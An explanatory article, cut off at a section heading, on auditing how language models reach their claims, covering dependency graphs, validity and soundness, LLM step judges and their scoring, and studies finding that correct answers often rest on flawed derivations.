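# Verifying how a language model reached a claim, compared with judging the claim itself

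## What is the difference between judging an answer and checking its reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers a question by generating more text a fragment at a time. Its answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are right, so people who rely on them need a way to check them. They can make a content judgement, which means deciding whether the final statement is correct or acceptable. They can also do a structural audit, which means examining how the model reached that statement by tracing where each claim came from, which claims rest on which others, and whether each has the support it needs. The two checks can disagree about the same output, because bad reasoning can lead to a true statement and careful reasoning can lead to a false one.

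Many current models work through a problem in text before answering. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, gives an audit something to inspect. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides an exchange into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents a search system fetched for it.

A correct answer is weak evidence of a correct trace. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives the example of a test question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model whose training data included the definition can choose "appeal to ignorance" without any reasoning. On harder questions, a model may write several wrong steps and still reach the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark, ProcessBench, in which the share of correct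 answers with flawed traces reached 51.8 per cent on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

### Claims, premises and the arrows between them

An audit checks individual claims, which are statements that can be true or false. "The denominator is 3x − 7" is a claim, but "let me double-check that" is not. Auditors can choose how much text to count as one claim. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows anything from a single sentence to an entire proof. It also separates base claims, which come with the question or its source material, from derived claims, which the model adds.

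A premise is an earlier claim, or a passage in a source, that a step relies on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises more strictly, as the earlier steps that are together enough to verify it and are each needed to do so.

Entailment is the relation in which the premises, if true, make the conclusion true. In formal logic it either holds or fails. Ordinary language is looser, so some tools score entailment as a probability. In an example from You et al., Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. It is likely but not certain that she is going for an evening run, and a scoring model might give that claim 0.85. Nothing in the description implies that she lives in Philadelphia, but that may still be true, so "not entailed" does not mean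 "false".

A dependency graph represents an argument by drawing an arrow from each premise to the claims that rest on it. The arrows never form a circle, because each step can rely only on earlier ones. The graph records everything the writer relied on, including what the writer should not have relied on. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) contains instructions for having a language model draw such graphs, with a worked example in which someone factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5). The factoring is wrong, but the sample answer keeps the arrow into that step and the arrows out of it, because without them an auditor could not see which later steps the error affected.

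*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 real traces from five models as graphs. Traces averaged about 456 nodes for one reasoning model on competition mathematics, and 29 for a model without special training in reasoning on debating questions. Many of the nodes are plans, expressions of doubt and restatements rather than claims. The average number of arrows into a node stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 for every model and task. So even in a very long trace, an auditor checking one step usually has only a little earlier text to compare it with, provided somebody has found the right text.

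### True, valid and sound

Logicians distinguish truth, validity and soundness, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Lander University's course notes *Truth, Validity, and Soundness* use "true" for statements and "valid" for arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were, but it is unsound because the premises are false. It is harder to spot an invalid argument when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican,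 so John Paul II is a pope. Each of these statements was true when he was alive, but the argument is invalid because a gardener could also live at the Vatican without being a pope.

A sound argument always has a true conclusion. Finding a hole in an argument shows that the argument fails to establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Much practical reasoning does not aim at validity. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises are supposed to give some grounds for it. A doctor's diagnosis and a manager's explanation of last month's figures are inductive, so an auditor has to ask how much support their premises give.

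### A worked example

Suppose a source document records that a clinic saw 120 patients in May and 150 in June. A model reads it and writes four steps.

| Step | Rests on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. May had 120 patients. | the source | supported |
| 2. June had 180 patients. | the source | miscopied |
| 3. So visits rose by 60, or 50 per cent. | steps 1 and 2 | inherited error |
| 4. So the new booking system works. | step 3 | unsupported |

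In the graph, arrows run from the source to steps 1 and 2, from each of those steps to step 3, and from step 3 to step 4.

The trouble starts at step 2, where 150 has become 180. Step 3 is faultless as arithmetic: 180 less 120 is 60, and 60 is half of 120. It is wrong only because one of its premises is wrong. The true rise is 30 patients, or 25 per cent. Such a step is an inherited error; Mukherjee and colleagues use the term "accumulation error" and You and colleagues "propagated error" for the same thing. (Step 3 also slides from patients to visits, which is harmless only if each patient came once. Let us grant that here, though real audits run into unstated premises of this kind all the time.)

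Step 4 has a different defect. Correcting the June figure fixes step 3 but not step 4, because a rise of 25 per cent does not show that a booking system works any more than a rise of 50 per cent does. The source does not mention a booking system, or record whether visits usually go up in June or whether a nearby clinic had closed. The label "unsupported" means only that the source contains no evidence about whether the booking system works, so the system may still be excellent.

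You et al. give a similar example from algebra. The question states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the model miscopies the fraction as 3/5. It then makes an invalid inference, deriving 5x = 9x − 20 when the last term should be 21, since 3 × 7 = 21. Its final step, x = 5, follows validly from that false equation. The correct answer to the original question is 14.

A reader who sees only step 4 of the clinic example can notice that the claim is strong and ask what supports it. A reader who knows the clinic may know that it has no new booking system, or that the system fails every Monday, and can reject the claim outright. That is a judgement about content, and local knowledge can make it a good one. But neither reader can tell from step 4 alone that a figure differs from the one in the source, that the model has doubled the size of the increase, or even that the claim has anything to do with patient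 numbers.

A reader who has all four steps but not the source can see the leap from step 3 to step 4. Only a reader who also has the source can tell that the figure in step 2 was miscopied, because steps 1 to 3 agree with one another. A claim is grounded when an unbroken line of support connects it to the source or the question. In this trace, only step 1 is grounded.

### Three kinds of path

So far, "the path" has meant the written trace. An auditor might also follow two other paths, and evidence about one path does not necessarily apply to the others.

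The written trace is the easiest to get at, since anyone who can read can inspect it. Its weakness is that it is one more thing the model has generated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of record-keeping for models that use tools and carry out tasks, observe that a trace is text the model emitted and not an observation of the computation behind the output. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on something it never mentions. Whether the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer is the question of faithfulness. (Some authors also use that word for agreement with a source document, for which "source support" is clearer.)

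The second path is the chain of documents and intermediate texts. Many systems summarise chapters, then summarise the summaries, then write a report, and a figure can go wrong at any stage. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) represents this process as a graph in which the nodes are passages of text and an arrow means that one passage was an input to another. It uses the graph for provenance, meaning how a claim may have come from the source through the texts in between, and error localization, meaning the stage at which unsupported content probably entered. If the clinic's register gave 150 and an automatic monthly summary gave 180, then the model copied its input correctly and the summary needs repair. Following such chains by hand is often impractical, since one process studied in the paper produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts.

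Third, there is the computation inside the model, the arithmetic on large arrays of numbers that produces each next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parts of this computation in Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The researchers drew an attribution graph, an approximate map of how internal features (patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept) influenced one another and the output. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to lead to "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. As a test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model wrote none of these intermediate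 steps. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so they needed the test to check the graph against the model itself.

An arrow therefore means something different on each path. In an argument, it means that one claim is offered as support for another. In a chain of documents, it means that one text was used to produce another, and inside the model it means that one thing causally affected another. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing support from influence, since a false item in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. In the clinic case, the model might have favoured the booking system because the person asking had praised it. The praise would then have influenced step 4, but no arrow in the four-step graph would show this.

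### Judges, and how to score them

A person can check the four steps in the clinic example, but for a trace of several hundred steps, researchers usually turn to a second language model. The simplest method is to ask this model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, whether an answer or a step is correct. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, researchers usually ask the judge whether the whole trace is correct, where the first wrong step is, or whether a single step is correct given the query and the steps before it.

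The same step can correctly pass or fail depending on how the judge's instructions are worded. In *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from the research organisation Ought, the judge decides whether a step is correct on the assumption that the previous steps are. Step 3 of the clinic example passes under that instruction. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instruct their judges of mathematics to reject any step that contains an error or builds on one, and step 3 would fail under that instruction.

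Judges can also assign low probabilities to correct reasoning. The tutorial's example is a four-step calculation about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people, and every step is correct. The judge gave the steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 of being correct. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives the whole argument a probability of 0.18.

Researchers measure how good a checker is by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who have examined the same steps. Sensitivity is the share of good steps that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of bad steps that it flags. This may confuse readers who know the terms from medicine, where a sensitive test is one that catches the disease, because here the "positive" case is a good step.

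Both numbers are necessary because either is easy to maximise alone. Take 100 steps, of which 90 are good. A checker that accepts everything agrees with the human labels 90 per cent of the time and has a sensitivity of 100 per cent. Its specificity is zero, so it is worthless for finding errors. Kohli and colleagues therefore combine the two in a balanced score, their harmonic mean:

balanced score = 2 × sensitivity × specificity ÷ (sensitivity + specificity)

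This is zero for a checker that accepts everything and zero for one that flags everything.

The scores also depend on what the human labellers count as bad. A judge that sees the clinic trace without its source might accept steps 1 to 3 and flag step 4. If inherited errors count as bad, there are three bad steps, the judge has caught one, and its specificity is 33 per cent. If they count as good, there are two bad steps, and the same verdicts give a specificity of 50 per cent. Kohli and colleagues faced a similar choice with medical reasoning, where physicians could label steps as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partly true. They counted only the correct steps as good, on the ground that a partly true statement about a patient can still mislead and should go to a human for review.

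## What can a checked path assure us of?

An LLM judge that approves an answer gives an unconditional verdict that the answer is correct. That verdict is only as reliable as the judge, and a user who doubts it can do little except ask another judge. An auditor who approves a path finds instead that the conclusion follows from named premises, so it is true if they are true.

In the clinic example, an auditor could certify that if the clinic saw 120 patients in May and 150 in June, the number rose by 30. The auditor doesn't need to know whether those counts are right. Someone with access to the register can check them, and anyone can redo the subtraction.

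The case for auditing paths is that it splits one large question, which perhaps nobody available can answer, into smaller ones that different people can take separately. But a successful check shows only that the conclusion is true if the premises are, and for an inductive step it only estimates how strongly the premises, if true, would support the conclusion. It also assesses only the written argument, whether or not the model relied on it.

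### Good paths, bad paths, right and wrong answers

Suppose the question is how many more patients the clinic saw in June than in May. A good or bad path can lead to a right or wrong answer, which gives four cases.

| What happened | Path | Answer | Checker who knows the true rise | Auditor who has the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads 120 and 150 and subtracts. | good | 30, right | accepts | accepts |
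| The model misreads the figures as 130 and 160. | bad | 30, right | accepts | rejects |
| The model reads 120 and 150, but a clerk had typed 150 when the true June figure was 140. | good | 30, wrong | rejects | accepts |
| The model misreads 150 as 180. | bad | 60, wrong | rejects | rejects |

When the model misreads both figures by ten, the errors cancel and the answer is right. They would not cancel if the model then used the same figures to work out the percentage, because 30 is 25 per cent of 120 but only 23 per cent of 130. So errors in the path matter even when the answer is right, at least to anyone who plans to reuse the working.

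Checking the steps from the document to the answer cannot reveal the clerk's mistake. The auditor's verdict was still accurate, because the rise would have been 30 if the register had been right. The user goes wrong only by taking the verdict to mean that the rise was 30.

### How often do right answers have flawed derivations?

How often the reasoning is flawed depends on the model, the problems and what counts as a flaw. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from a few per cent to more than 90 per cent.

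Some of the best evidence comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), for which 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics marked 5,062 proofs written by language models. For one set of problems, the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. Requiring a correct proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30 per cent. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time, which implies that each was wrong about one time in twenty.

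Newer models do better on problems of this kind. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) counted a solution to a competition problem as correct only if the answer was right and every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4 per cent of 382 problems, so at most 6.6 per cent of its attempts reached the right answer with incomplete working. The marker was also a language model and was 93.5 per cent accurate on a sample of 200 solutions, so its error rate was about as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate.

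Small models are much worse at giving sound reasoning for their correct answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between 50 and 69 per cent of their correct answers came with reasoning that scored below the study's threshold. The problem was worst on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

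Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, found the most extreme rate of right answers with unsupported derivations. They had a seven-billion-parameter model attempt hard geometry problems 16 times each. For each of 195 problems that it had answered correctly at least once, they took one derivation that reached the right number and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given facts supported it, without revealing whether the answer was right. GPT-5.4 judged 12 derivations to be supported, rejected 181 and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they examined. However, these were selected traces from a small model, on problems that had mostly defeated a specialised solver, and about 12 per cent of the rejections depended on details of the figure that the text did not fully determine. The result shows that right answers can frequently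 come with unsupported derivations, but it should not serve as an estimate for models in general.

Flawed reasoning can also pass a check. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Theoria, which rewrites an answer as a series of justified steps, has language models judge each step, and certifies the answer or declines to. On graduate-level science questions, it certified 105 answers, of which 92 matched the answer key. An outside LLM auditor that did not have the key rejected the reasoning behind 25 of those 92. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, since the auditor saw only a shortened version of the steps and no human reviewed its verdicts.

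Readers could easily mistake the results of two other benchmarks for rates of faulty reasoning. *DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace perfect if its answer is right and every step before the answer is used in a later step. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode gave right answers 64.0 per cent of the time and perfect traces 35.9 per cent. But a trace can fail this test because a true step goes unused, and the test doesn't cover whether the steps are true. The clinic trace with 130 and 160 is perfect by this definition, because it uses every step and ends at the right answer, 30.

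The second benchmark comes from *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts the best answer score, 5.8 out of 10, with an average score of 4.36 when steps count. A fairer comparison is with the best score when steps count, which was 5.14. The step score also deducts points from traces that are longer or shorter than a reference solution, so even that gap doesn't reflect correctness alone.

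### Working without an answer key

An auditor who checks the path does not need to know the right answer. This helps when nobody knows it or when the official answer is wrong, which happens quite often on hard questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level problems, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. For another question, on metal fatigue, the reference answer assumed a maximum of 10⁷ loading cycles, although 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 10⁶ would be marked wrong however well it reasoned. An auditor could record the choice as a premise and pass reasoning that used either number.

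Experts re-marked several physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and concluded that such flaws make leading models look substantially weaker than they are. They also warned that training a model against a faulty answer key can penalise correct reasoning.

A checker's measured error rate can depend on how disputes with the answer key are settled. In *Theoria* (2026), an earlier test with stronger models, the system certified 105 answers to 185 exam questions (the match with the 105 above is a coincidence). Marked strictly against the key, 8.6 per cent of the certified answers were wrong. When the researchers gave credit for answers defensible under another convention or reading of the question, none were wrong. Which figure a reader accepts will depend on whether they trust the key or the researchers' adjudication.

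### Revising conclusions and locating errors

If the clinic discovers that its June figure was wrong, someone has to find every conclusion that relied on it. Computer scientists built programs for this job decades before language models existed. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stored each belief with its reasons. When a reason no longer held, the program withdrew every belief that depended on it and had no other support. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version (1986) labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it held.

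In de Kleer's scheme, "the number rose by 30" would have a label naming the May and June entries in the register. If the appointments software independently gave the same totals, the label would gain a second set of assumptions, and the claim would still have support even if the register turned out to be worthless. Programs like de Kleer's received their dependencies from the problem-solving software they served. An auditor of ordinary prose has to work out the dependencies first, and can get them wrong.

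An audit can also show where an argument failed, which became important when researchers began to train language models on mathematics. A trainer can reward a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or give feedback on each step (process supervision). Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems and found that both produced similar numbers of right answers, but that the reasoning behind those answers was reliable only with feedback on steps or a learned imitation of it. Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and found that a checker trained on step labels was also better than one trained on final answers at picking out solutions with the right answer.

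Knowing where an argument fails is valuable because the faulty part can be very small. For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), research mathematicians marked models' proofs of problems in their own specialities. The paper reports that models usually add just one assumption or false claim that makes the problem much easier, often introducing it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so agreement between them can falsely reassure a user. GPT-5.4 scored 75 per cent on the benchmark's short-answer questions and completed an estimated 49 per cent of the proofs. The two figures cover different sets of problems, so the difference between them does not measure how often a correct answer comes with a faulty proof.

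An audit can fail without finding an error. Gupta and colleagues examined one run of 100 problems, of which 88 ran to completion. In 52 of those 88, the system failed to rewrite the answer in its own format, so the steps never reached a judge. A user who saw only "declined" might have thought the system had found an error.

### Can the checker know less than the author?

The most ambitious claim for path checking is that it would let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise systems that know more than they do. An undated essay, *Safety Cases Are Dependency Graphs That Nobody Maintains*, makes this argument under the name "structural oversight". The engineer who wrote it is building Scholion, a system meant to extract the claims in research documents and track which depend on which. A safety case is an organised argument that a system is safe to use, and the engineer complains that its dependencies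 exist mostly in prose and in researchers' heads.

The engineer argues that supervising stronger systems is partly a problem of structure, though people usually see it as one of knowledge. Without assessing every claim on its merits, a judge with the dependency graph can check that conclusions depend on their stated premises, that the claims most relied on have adequate support, and that somebody is monitoring the cruxes, the claims without which the conclusion would fail.

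The essay's example is Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. As the engineer reads it, decisions to release a model depend on capability assessments, which depend on a schedule of tests, which depends on informal forecasts of how fast capabilities will grow. The policy describes the forecasting methods as open research questions. A reader who could never make such a forecast can still notice that the test schedule, the assessments and the release decisions all depend on one.

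The engineer proposes three tests and sets out in advance what would count as success or as a reason to stop.

| Test | Success | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Extract claims and dependencies, beginning with 20 to 50 AI safety papers | An F1 score above 70 per cent for claims and above 50 per cent for dependencies, against expert annotation | Agreement among the human annotators below a kappa of 0.4 |
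| Match claims across a known chain of three to five papers | More than 60 per cent of proposed matches are right, and they include more than 40 per cent of the true ones | So many false matches that every claim seems to depend on every other |
| Give the graph to a safety researcher | The researcher finds a non-obvious weakness faster than in prose | Experts consistently find the graph less useful than their existing tools |

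The F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that the system found. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. The engineer reports that human annotators in earlier research on argument structure reached kappas between 0.35 and 0.63. The first stopping point is therefore within the range people usually achieve, and the project could well end there.

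Scholion is still a proposal. The engineer has built prototypes of the interface and traced some dependencies by hand, but gives no results for any of the three tests. Even if all three succeeded, they would not settle the central claim, because none of them has a less knowledgeable checker review the work of a more knowledgeable author. The last test measures how quickly an expert works.

The closest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave olympiad-level proofs to two leading models and four smaller ones and compared their verdicts with those of human graders. The weakest model's average accuracy across good and bad proofs, with each kind weighted equally, was 76.6 per cent and the strongest's was 87.7 per cent, a small gap for such a large difference in size. The gap comes almost entirely from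 the smaller models accepting flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting good proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

In one failure, a small model repeated an invalid inference from the proof and accepted it as valid. In another, it found a gap, filled it with its own argument and passed the proof. Better instructions helped a good deal. The researchers combined 12 verdicts obtained with varied instructions and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable, which raised one small model's score from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent on one set of proofs.

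The experiment supports the old idea that checking a proof is easier than writing one, so a checker can be a weaker mathematician than the author, up to a point. But the small models know a great deal of mathematics, and they read whole proofs in prose without any graph. The experiment doesn't show that someone with a graph and little knowledge of the subject could check a proof as well as they did.

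### Validity, origin and judgement

A valid argument can have a false conclusion, as in the golden toasters example. Defenders of path checking can accept this objection, because they promise only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. The user can see from a list of the premises what remains to be checked.

Users can also use the list to judge how cautious to be about an answer. Theoria sometimes certifies an answer only after adding a premise missing from the original solution. Gupta and colleagues found that 52 of the 54 answers certified without additions matched the answer key, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. Some additions were harmless, such as a choice of units for a calculation in relativity. Others changed the question, for instance by restricting a discussion of high energies to one family of theories. The two groups contain different questions, so the added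 premises may not have caused the difference. Still, a user who saw those premises would have had good reason to be more cautious about the answers.

A second objection is that where a claim came from does not settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. The clinic's true rise was 30, even if a model reached that number by misreading both figures.

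An auditor who finds a fault in the model's derivation can properly conclude only that the user has one less reason to believe the claim. This matters little if the user has other reasons, but if the derivation was the only one, the user has no more reason to believe the claim than before asking. A good origin doesn't settle whether a claim is true either. A claim copied faithfully from an official register could still be wrong, because the clerk may have mistyped the entry.

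The most serious objection is that checking a link requires some judgement about content. The graph can show that a link exists, but somebody still has to decide whether one step supports the next. For example, to decide whether a rise in clinic visits supports "the new booking system works", an auditor needs to know what else makes visits rise.

That decision can be unstable. In a case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini graded the same proof 16 times under each of two sets of instructions. A human had given the proof 1 out of 7. Under the "blind" instructions, the model's average grade was 2.94, and it wrote that a key inequality was "asserted without clear derivation". Under fuller instructions that included a marking scheme, it gave the proof 7 every time and called the argument about the same inequality "clear and valid".

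An argument can look orderly and still contain steps that do not follow. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined 50 proofs that its grading system had misgraded. The system sometimes gave high marks to solutions whose sections and lemmas resembled the marking scheme even though a central claim was false. One proof built an elaborate argument from a height function but never verified that the paths in it did not cross, which the proof required.

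The reply is that judgements about links are smaller than judgements about conclusions, and easier to repeat. Checking whether 3 × 7 is 20 still means judging content, but most adults can do it, and two people who disagree can find out who is right. If someone can translate the reasoning into a formal language, software can check the links mechanically. This reply works well for arithmetic but less well for the booking system, where the last link is hardly easier to judge than the conclusion. An argument can also pass a check of each link on its own and still be wrong.

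### When it is better to test the answer

When a user needs only the answer and not the argument, a step audit should be compared with whatever else the same money would buy. The simplest alternative is voting, in which the user asks the model the same question several times and accepts an answer only if enough of the attempts agree, without anyone looking at the reasoning.

Gupta and colleagues made this comparison on their science questions, where the model's first answer was right 56.3 per cent of the time. Theoria answered 35 per cent of the questions and was right on 87.6 per cent of those. A vote among eight attempts, which used roughly the same amount of generated text, also answered 35 per cent and was right on 82.9 per cent of those. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 8.2 points in favour of voting to 18.5 points in favour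 of the audit. A vote among 30 attempts answered 41 per cent of the questions and was right on 92.7 per cent of those, but it used about one and a half times as much text as the audit. On easier mathematics problems, which the model already got right more than 93 per cent of the time, certification raised accuracy by less than five points and left 13 to 27 per cent of the attempts without an answer.

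Answers and paths can also be checked together. Petrov and colleagues wanted to study proofs, but they deliberately chose problems with known answers. Checking solutions against those answers removes the ones that reach a wrong answer, which leaves fewer flawed solutions for a fairly weak judge of the steps to catch.

Testing the result is clearly better when the result is an object that a computer can inspect. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, gave models 50 olympiad problems whose solutions involve constructing something, such as a colouring or a tiling. An LLM judge marked each proof, and a short program checked the construction itself. GPT-5.5 averaged 72.3 per cent for its proofs, but 68.4 per cent after the researchers marked down high-scoring proofs whose constructions failed. Many of those proofs asserted that a suitable object existed without fully describing it, and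 the judge had let this pass. (A sound construction in the wrong format fails too, so the program can be unfair.)

The researchers use a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as an illustration. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column. The answer is 2,112. Without reading the proof, a program can confirm that a proposed arrangement of 2,112 tiles works. But somebody has to check an argument to know that 2,111 tiles would never be enough.

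## How are the steps of a written argument linked and checked?

A language model usually writes its reasoning as a sequence of steps and seldom states which earlier steps each one relies on, so an auditor has to find these links before checking them. In Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC), a method from Mukherjee et al., a language model does both and labels each step as correct or as containing some kind of error. Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), a method from You et al., gives each step a score between 0 and 1 that allows for doubt about the steps before it.

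### Finding the premises

In PARC, a step's premises must together be enough to verify the step, and each premise must be needed. Step 0 consists of the problem statement and general mathematical principles, so a step that multiplies out a bracket doesn't need an earlier step explaining how brackets work.

In the clinic example, the premises of step 3 ("visits rose by 60") are steps 1 and 2, which give the figures for May and June. The definition can allow more than one set of premises for the same step. If the model had copied both figures correctly, for example, a checker could verify the rise either from steps 1 and 2 or directly from the source.

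Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of extracting premises. In the aggregative approach, the model receives the question and all the steps so far, and lists the premises of the latest step. This takes one request per step. In the dyadic approach, the model classifies each earlier step separately as a premise or not. This requires many more requests, since a ten-step trace contains 45 pairs of steps.

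The dyadic approach was also less accurate. Precision is the share of listed premises that are real, and recall is the share of real premises that the model lists. On correct solutions to school word problems, the switch to pairs raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7 to 99.0 per cent but cut its precision from 89.4 to 75.3 per cent. Models tended to list indirect premises, as if step 4 of the clinic example rested directly on the May figure. Asking about pairs also fits the definition poorly, since neither month's figure is enough to verify a rise without the other. (A hypergraph, in which one link can join several premises to a conclusion, can record that they work together.)

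To test the method, the researchers built a dataset called PERL from 607 solutions written by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 203 reached the right answer and 214 reached the wrong one. The other 190 were correct solutions that GPT-4o had altered by inserting an error and adjusting the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers then checked 71 samples and found problems with four premise labels and five error labels.

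The table gives results for the aggregative approach on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% | 89.3% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3% | 97.6% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4% | 63.5% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.1% | 95.4% | 72.6% | 88.6% |
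| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 86.2% | 57.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% |

The researchers regard recall as the more important measure. Suppose the model lists only the May figure as a premise of "visits rose by 60". The checker cannot verify the subtraction without the June figure, and may reject a valid step. The graph also lacks the arrow from step 2 to step 3, so an auditor who later finds the copying error won't know that it affects step 3. If the model instead lists both figures and an irrelevant sentence, the checker can still verify the subtraction.

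Extra premises, however, bring back some of the distracting text that PARC is meant to remove. If an extra premise is wrong, the step will also appear to inherit an unrelated error. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) warns that one wrong link into a step that joins two lines of reasoning can contaminate the final answer.

The aggregative approach is still in use. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that also gives a model all the text before each step and asks it for that step's premises. The tool then adds outside fact-checking and formal logic checks.

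### Checking the steps and following the errors

Once it has the links, PARC checks each step for two kinds of error. First, a model checks the step alone for calculation mistakes. Then it looks at the step with only its premises to decide whether the step is consistent with them. Using a wrong value from an earlier step counts as an inconsistency.

A program then searches the graph for inherited errors. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program relabels the step as an inherited error. That step then counts as wrong too, so steps that rely on it can also be relabeled. In the clinic example, the model should catch the miscopied June figure in step 2 and accept the subtraction in step 3. The program would then follow the arrow between them and relabel step 3.

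The researchers compared PARC with a judge that labeled each step after seeing the question and all the steps so far. They report that PARC raised average accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Individual results varied more, with Qwen 2.5 72B gaining 17.5 points on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B losing 5.3 points on MATH.

Much of the gain came from reducing the models' tendency to call every step correct. With the full text in view, Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, labelled every step correctly in the good GSM8K solutions but only 41 per cent of steps in the solutions with wrong answers. PARC made models flag more errors, sometimes in steps that were correct. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on good GSM8K solutions fell from 91.9 to 65.4 per cent. Accuracy generally fell much less for larger models, and GPT-4o's did not fall on that set.

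PERL also made it possible to measure inherited errors separately. They are about as common as original ones, with 741 inherited and 764 original. The table shows how often two models correctly labeled each type of step in GSM8K solutions that reached a wrong answer.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, full text | Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
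| Original error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Inherited error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The large improvement on inherited errors comes partly from better bookkeeping. The ordinary judge had to recognize that a step was valid in itself while also keeping track of an error in an earlier step it depended on. PARC leaves the tracking to a program, which does it mechanically. But if the model misses the original error, the program can't identify the steps that inherit it.

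Better links alone would not have helped much. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.5 per cent when given the reference premises and 81.9 per cent with the premises it had found itself. The stronger models' main weakness was therefore in judging steps, at least in solutions that averaged about seven steps.

Models were also better at detecting planted errors than natural ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o with PARC scored 86.7 per cent on solutions with a planted error and 65.2 per cent on solutions with natural errors. Tests that use planted errors, including several described below, may therefore make a checker look better than it would be in practice.

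### Scoring a step whose premises are doubtful

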